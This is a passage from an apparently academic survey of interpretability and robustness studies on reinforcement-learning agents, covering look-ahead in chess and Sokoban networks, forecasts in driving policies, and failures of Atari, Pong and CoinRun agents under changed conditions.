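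*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz also studied positions with two lines of roughly equal strength. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both. This is closer to comparing plans than anything in the Sokoban agent, although Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

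The evidence for anticipation is weakest for the opponent's moves, which the player does not control. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which the landing square of the opponent's reply had a significant direct effect of its own, although probes could decode some information about the reply. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The third move works only after that reply, so the network has to account for it somehow, but it could do so with a rule as simple as "the opponent will take the piece".

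The chess network learned by imitating the results of searches run with an earlier network, as Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix, so its training targets were already the product of looking ahead. The chess results show that a network can do some look-ahead in a single pass, but the Sokoban results are stronger evidence that networks can learn look-ahead from reward alone.

### Correct look-ahead and the wrong move

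An agent can look ahead correctly and still act badly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activations in the same chess network into its output stage to see which move the network would have played at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer's activations produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such cases, nearly half of them puzzles that end in checkmate.

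The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with that move's landing square still made the correct first move less likely. The network's estimate of who would win favoured the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. But the later layers increasingly favoured cautious moves, whereas 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

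The training targets don't explain the network's mistakes, because the original training search, when run on the puzzles, gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The researchers suggest that cautious moves are usually right in the games the network learned from, and that the network still prefers them in rare positions where they are wrong.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers broke down the network's computation into simpler features and found that it had given too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of White's own pawns. This is a single case, but they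 also found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's results on alternative lines.

Salfinger had difficulty telling from the outside why an agent failed, but looking inside the network can reveal the reason. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the hidden layers show that the fault lay mostly in the choice of action. A wrong action is therefore poor evidence that a policy failed to anticipate what comes next.

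### Foraging over thousands of steps

In Sokoban and chess, the agent sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed recurrent agents in a 96-by-96 grid where they could see only a 9-by-11 window. To earn reward, the agents had to keep up their health, food, water and energy while avoiding predators. They first explored in widening loops, then returned fairly directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more prey and met fewer predators.

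An agent could produce this planned-looking behaviour from memory of what happened at each place, without predicting what will happen there. The evidence about the future comes from linear decoders, which recovered the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead more accurately than a baseline based on how far it usually moves, but this is again the agent's own future. Part of the advantage could also come from the agent's present position, since an agent at the edge of the grid can only move along the edge or inward.

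The agents whose positions could be decoded were also trained with an auxiliary loss for estimating their current position. When agents were trained without this loss, the decoders did no better than the baseline, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that reward alone did not teach the network to encode its position. The study therefore shows that an agent with no built-in world model can behave as if it planned, but gives little support to the idea that reward produces the forecasts. The researchers also did not report editing the memory to see whether the agents changed course.

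### Forecasts about other drivers

A driving policy has to anticipate the movements of vehicles it does not control. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with reinforcement learning and another to copy recorded drivers. They also examined SMART, an existing network that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. They used linear probes to predict where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of cells 12.5 metres wide. The probes generally did better on the hidden layers than on the raw input.

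With more training scenes, the two driving policies came to favour vehicles that would be close to the car one second later. But among nearby vehicles, they still did not clearly separate those coming closer from those moving away, which is the distinction that the pedestrian crossing requires. Even so, the reward-trained policy drove well, eventually covering 99% of the distance to its goals. Both policies left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, so they seem to have used other cars partly as a cue for something else.

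In episodes that ended in a collision, the probes' signal for the area around the car rose clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Both policies showed this pattern, though the one trained by reward had few collisions to analyse. These episodes are a biased sample, because a policy that anticipates a dangerous vehicle in time will usually avoid it, so the result does not show that forecasts are generally late. It is consistent with behaviour following the forecast, and a comparison with dangerous encounters that ended safely would test this.

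Jeon and colleagues also edited the forecasts by changing the early-layer activations for another vehicle, either to make it seem about to cross the car's path or to correct a wrong forecast. They then used a second probe to read the car's own planned path from a later layer. The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for the policy trained by reward and in 36 of 59 for the one that copied drivers. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a forecast about others affects an agent's plan.

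The evidence that policies anticipate what comes next is still limited. The researchers measured the plan that the probe decoded, not how the car then drove, and only 5 of the 58 cases for the reward-trained policy involved correcting a mistake. In more than a third of the cases, the plan did not change. Some plans stayed close to the right path even when the forecast for the other vehicle was wrong, so the policy does not always need an accurate forecast.

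### From grids to camera images

In JDL terms, all of these agents started at about Level 1, because none of them had to find objects in a camera image. Matiisen and colleagues' agents received coordinates, OpenAI Five a description of the game's characters and items, and the driving policies a list of vehicles and a map. The chess network received a separate grid for each type of piece. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their Sokoban agent a colour image, but each square was a single pixel and each type of object had its own colour.

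The Sokoban result is therefore strong evidence that reward can teach a network to project, but only when perception is easy. The result also depends on the network's memory having one position for each square of the board, which lets the same weights extend a route by one square anywhere on the board. In a camera image, a one-metre step covers many pixels if the pedestrian is near and few if she is far away, so a network would first have to learn something like a map of the road. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

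Other results show that networks trained on images by reward can detect objects, as in CoinRun. Researchers also probed the capture-the-flag agents for future events, though those agents were trained partly with auxiliary losses. Combining perception with projection may be harder than either alone, because forecasts magnify errors in perceived motion. In the small pedestrian network, an error of 10 centimetres in how far the pedestrian moved between the two frames shifts her projected position by 40 centimetres. Errors in perceived motion were also larger in the world models that learned from pixels.

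## Whether the representations hold up when the situation changes

A driver who understands the situation at a pedestrian crossing will brake for a pedestrian whatever the colour of her coat, and will stop braking once she has turned away, even though the view has hardly changed. Researchers can test a trained policy by changing how a situation looks, or by changing the situation itself while barely changing the image. Many policies that score well in training fail such tests.

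Salfinger sorts an agent's errors into four kinds. The agent may miss an object, misunderstand how the objects are related, wrongly anticipate what they will do, or understand the situation and still choose the wrong action. Suppose a car changes lanes and hits another vehicle. Its sensors may have missed the vehicle, or the car may have detected it and wrongly expected it to change lanes too. The crash looks the same in both cases, so we need evidence from inside the network to identify the error.

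### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built a Pong agent whose decisions people can read. The agent received a list of the objects on the screen, computed relations such as the distances between them, and chose its action with a decision tree. The tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

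A Pong agent can use the opponent's paddle to track the ball because the game makes the opponent follow it. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball was 0.996. The paddle may be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle this way.

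Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it went on playing. Agents trained on the ordinary game, including networks that had learned from pixels, fell to the level of random play. However, a missing paddle makes every frame unlike those in training, which could by itself confuse an agent. A better test keeps the opponent visible but stops it moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on six kinds of agent. The deep Q-network's average margin over its opponent fell from 19 points to −15, and four others ended between −13 and −18. Only IMPALA, which used a more complex network, still outscored its opponent on average, by 6 points instead of 9.

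Such a drop does not prove that an agent ignores the ball. Suppose the agent moves its paddle towards the height

$$a\,e + (1-a)\,y,$$

where $e$ is the opponent's height, $y$ is the ball's height and $a$ is a learned weight. In training $e$ and $y$ are nearly equal, so reward hardly favours one value of $a$ over another. When the opponent stops, the paddle is off by $a\,|e-y|$. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it misses if it is off by more than about 8. With the opponent 40 pixels from the ball, this happens whenever $a$ is above 0.2. An agent that relies mainly on the ball could still lose badly.

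Saliency maps left it unclear what the agents relied on. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests a sensible policy. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had found that a strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent.

The agent with the decision tree received the ball's position directly but relied on the wrong relation, as if being level with the opponent meant being level with the ball. A network that learns from pixels may not encode the ball at all. Researchers could check with a probe for the ball's height, but a probe trained on ordinary play could succeed by using the opponent's height instead, so they would need frames in which the two heights vary independently. If the probe failed on those frames, the network probably does not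 encode the ball. If it succeeded but the agent still followed the opponent, the error would lie in the relation or in the choice of action.

The problem is not hard to fix. When Delfosse and colleagues trained the decision-tree agent without the opponent in its input, it could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that varying the opponent's behaviour during training made a deep Q-network more robust.

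High scores in Pong are also poor evidence of projection. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the world models of five agents separately from the agents. The models were weaker than the agents' play suggested, and the same gap appeared across 26 Atari games.

### Easier versions of Atari games

Blüml and colleagues also changed other Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty unchanged. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. People did better on the changed version in 13 of 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change altered the maze.

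The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and most did far worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes.

| Change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
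| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The agents probably fail after colour changes because they don't detect the recoloured objects. Agents that received object positions instead of pixels were hardly affected by these changes. The grey images that the networks receive may be part of the cause, since a red figure may be hard to distinguish from its background in grey. To test whether object detection is the problem, researchers could patch in activations from an ordinary frame of Boxing while the network views the same scene with a red figure. If the network then acted normally, the later layers would be intact and the error would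 be in perception.

Agents given object positions also did badly when the rules or movements changed, so missed objects cannot explain all the failures. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes that normally drift. An agent that has learned to jump to where a floe will be may make an error of projection when the floe stands still. A probe for the floe's future position could test this. If the probe predicted that the still floe would drift, and the agent jumped to the predicted place, the error would be in the projection. If the probe predicted the position correctly and the agent still missed, the error would be in the choice of action.

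The zeros in Kangaroo have a simpler explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points. Removing the monkeys removes the agents' main source of points. The agents may assess the new scene correctly and still not climb, because they never learned to value reaching the joey. When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, the decision-tree agent learned to complete the level.

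Some agents benefited from easier conditions. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, the deep Q-network scored about four times as much and IMPALA about five times as much. These gains do not require much understanding, since still targets are easier to hit.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games from scratch, which let them change features fixed in the originals, such as ladder positions. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again generally did worse on the changed versions and rarely did better. The researchers also note that trained agents do not transfer directly between the original games and faithful copies, because minor programming differences disrupt them.

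### The coin that moved

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a game in which a figure has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was for reaching the coin. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

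An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slight variation in the coin's position during training was enough to change the agents' behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

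Langosco and colleagues also examined the value estimate that PPO trains alongside the policy. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the estimated value was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had come to depend on the agent being near the wall.

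These tests examine the network's outputs, so the hidden layers may still register the coin. Hilton and colleagues found activations that respond to coins in another CoinRun network. A probe for the moved coin's position could show whether this agent detects it. If the probe did no better than on an untrained network, the agent probably would not be detecting the coin. If the probe succeeded, but editing the encoded position did not change the agent's path, the agent would be detecting the coin without pursuing it. This would be the fourth kind of error, an unwanted choice of action, rather than a failure of assessment. Allchin similarly distinguishes perception gaps from planning gaps in hidden automata.

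Running past the coin may not even be an error. In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one the designers meant. This fits the third answer, since the agent never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level to earn the reward.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill using behaviour alone. They compare the probability of a path if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The method would help identify errors in the choice of action, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A path also doesn't show what the agent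 detected along the way.

### Keys, shapes and colours

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues seems to show two kinds of error. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it did not need, which looks like a wrong choice of action. The agent also sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. It seems to have misunderstood a relation, treating a key it already held as one still in the maze. If a probe of the hidden layers could not distinguish held keys from keys in the maze, that would support this diagnosis.

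In a third maze, the agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined such choices on a much larger scale and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. It is therefore hard to predict from a single experiment which of two equally good cues an agent will adopt.

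Brown and Young trained 108 agents from pixels to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and most of the agents then learned to reach a second object in another stage of training. The researchers tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

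$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If object A's score is one point above B's and B's is one point above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.73% of those remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

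In unfamiliar mazes, the agents could still find their way to an object, and their preferences were mostly consistent. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. This counts against the strict form of the third answer, since the agents kept preferences that their current reward did not require. But a fixed attraction to certain shapes and colours would produce the same consistency, so the result does not show that the agents assessed the scene as a whole.

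### Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers had learned to get in using ramps. For the new tasks, the researchers replaced the last layer of the network and trained the agents further, except in the counting task, where they kept the policy fixed. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents previously trained to explore for novelty.

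| New task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone behind a wall | Slightly worse than the agents that had explored |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower learning |

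The shelter result is surprising because building shelters was one of the hiders' main strategies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are "entangled", so further training cannot easily reuse one skill for another purpose. But further training changes the network, so slow learning is weak evidence about what the original network represented.

The counting task is a more direct test. Each agent stayed in one place and watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them. The researchers trained only a new output, much like a probe, that read the agent's memory and estimated how many boxes had gone each way. The agents' poor counting suggests that their memory didn't keep good track of where hidden objects had gone. Failure to detect the boxes is an unlikely explanation, because the agents received the positions of visible objects directly.

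In the shelter task, the agent might fail to represent which gaps are still open, or it might represent them but no longer be able to act on them. A probe for open gaps, applied before the further training, could distinguish these possibilities. If the probe succeeded, the problem would be in how the agent chooses actions.

### Two readings of the failures

Blüml and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that the agents never understood their situations, and conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. On this interpretation, an agent that understood Boxing would not need its figure to be a particular colour.

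The other interpretation is that an agent can represent a situation correctly in training by relying on a cue that later becomes misleading. Someone who tells the time by a station clock will be wrong after it stops, but still has a belief about the time. People also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as some of the Ms. Pac-Man players did when the maze changed. The two interpretations predict different results.

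| What researchers could check | If the agent has no representation of the situation | If its representation depends on a training cue |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes cause failure | Those that make the image look most different | Those that remove the cue or make it misleading |
| Behaviour during failure | Mostly erratic | Orderly, but guided by the cue |
| Activations during failure | No internal estimate that guides the action | A wrong estimate, which the action follows |
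| A little more variety in training | Helps mainly with similar images | Helps with many new cases |

CoinRun fits the second reading better, because the agents' behaviour stayed orderly and a few varied levels changed which goal they pursued. Breakout also supports it somewhat. Making all the bricks red hardly harmed the play of the deep Q-network or PPO, but making the paddle and ball red ruined it, even though this changes far less of the image. Failure seems to depend more on whether the objects that matter for the task have changed than on how different the whole image looks.

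Other results favour the first reading. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by a single pixel reduced the deep Q-network's average score from 4,173 to 1,314, and it is hard to name a reasonable cue that this would make misleading. The same change hardly affected PPO and IMPALA, however, so the weakness may be limited to particular networks. The comparison with people in the Atari tests also gives little support to the second reading, because people improved in most of the games where agents failed. But people had years of experience with moving objects, while each agent had seen only one game.

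None of these studies looked for a wrong internal estimate during failure, which is the check that would best separate the two readings. In Pong, researchers could find an activation pattern that normally matches the ball's height and see what happens to it when the opponent stops. Suppose the pattern stayed at the opponent's height and the agent's paddle followed it. A defender of implicit assessment would say that the network misrepresents the ball, while a sceptic would say that the pattern had only ever represented the opponent. Both descriptions fit ordinary training because the two heights almost always agree there. The defender's description would be more convincing if the network also used the pattern for something that concerns only the ball, such as predicting where it will bounce.
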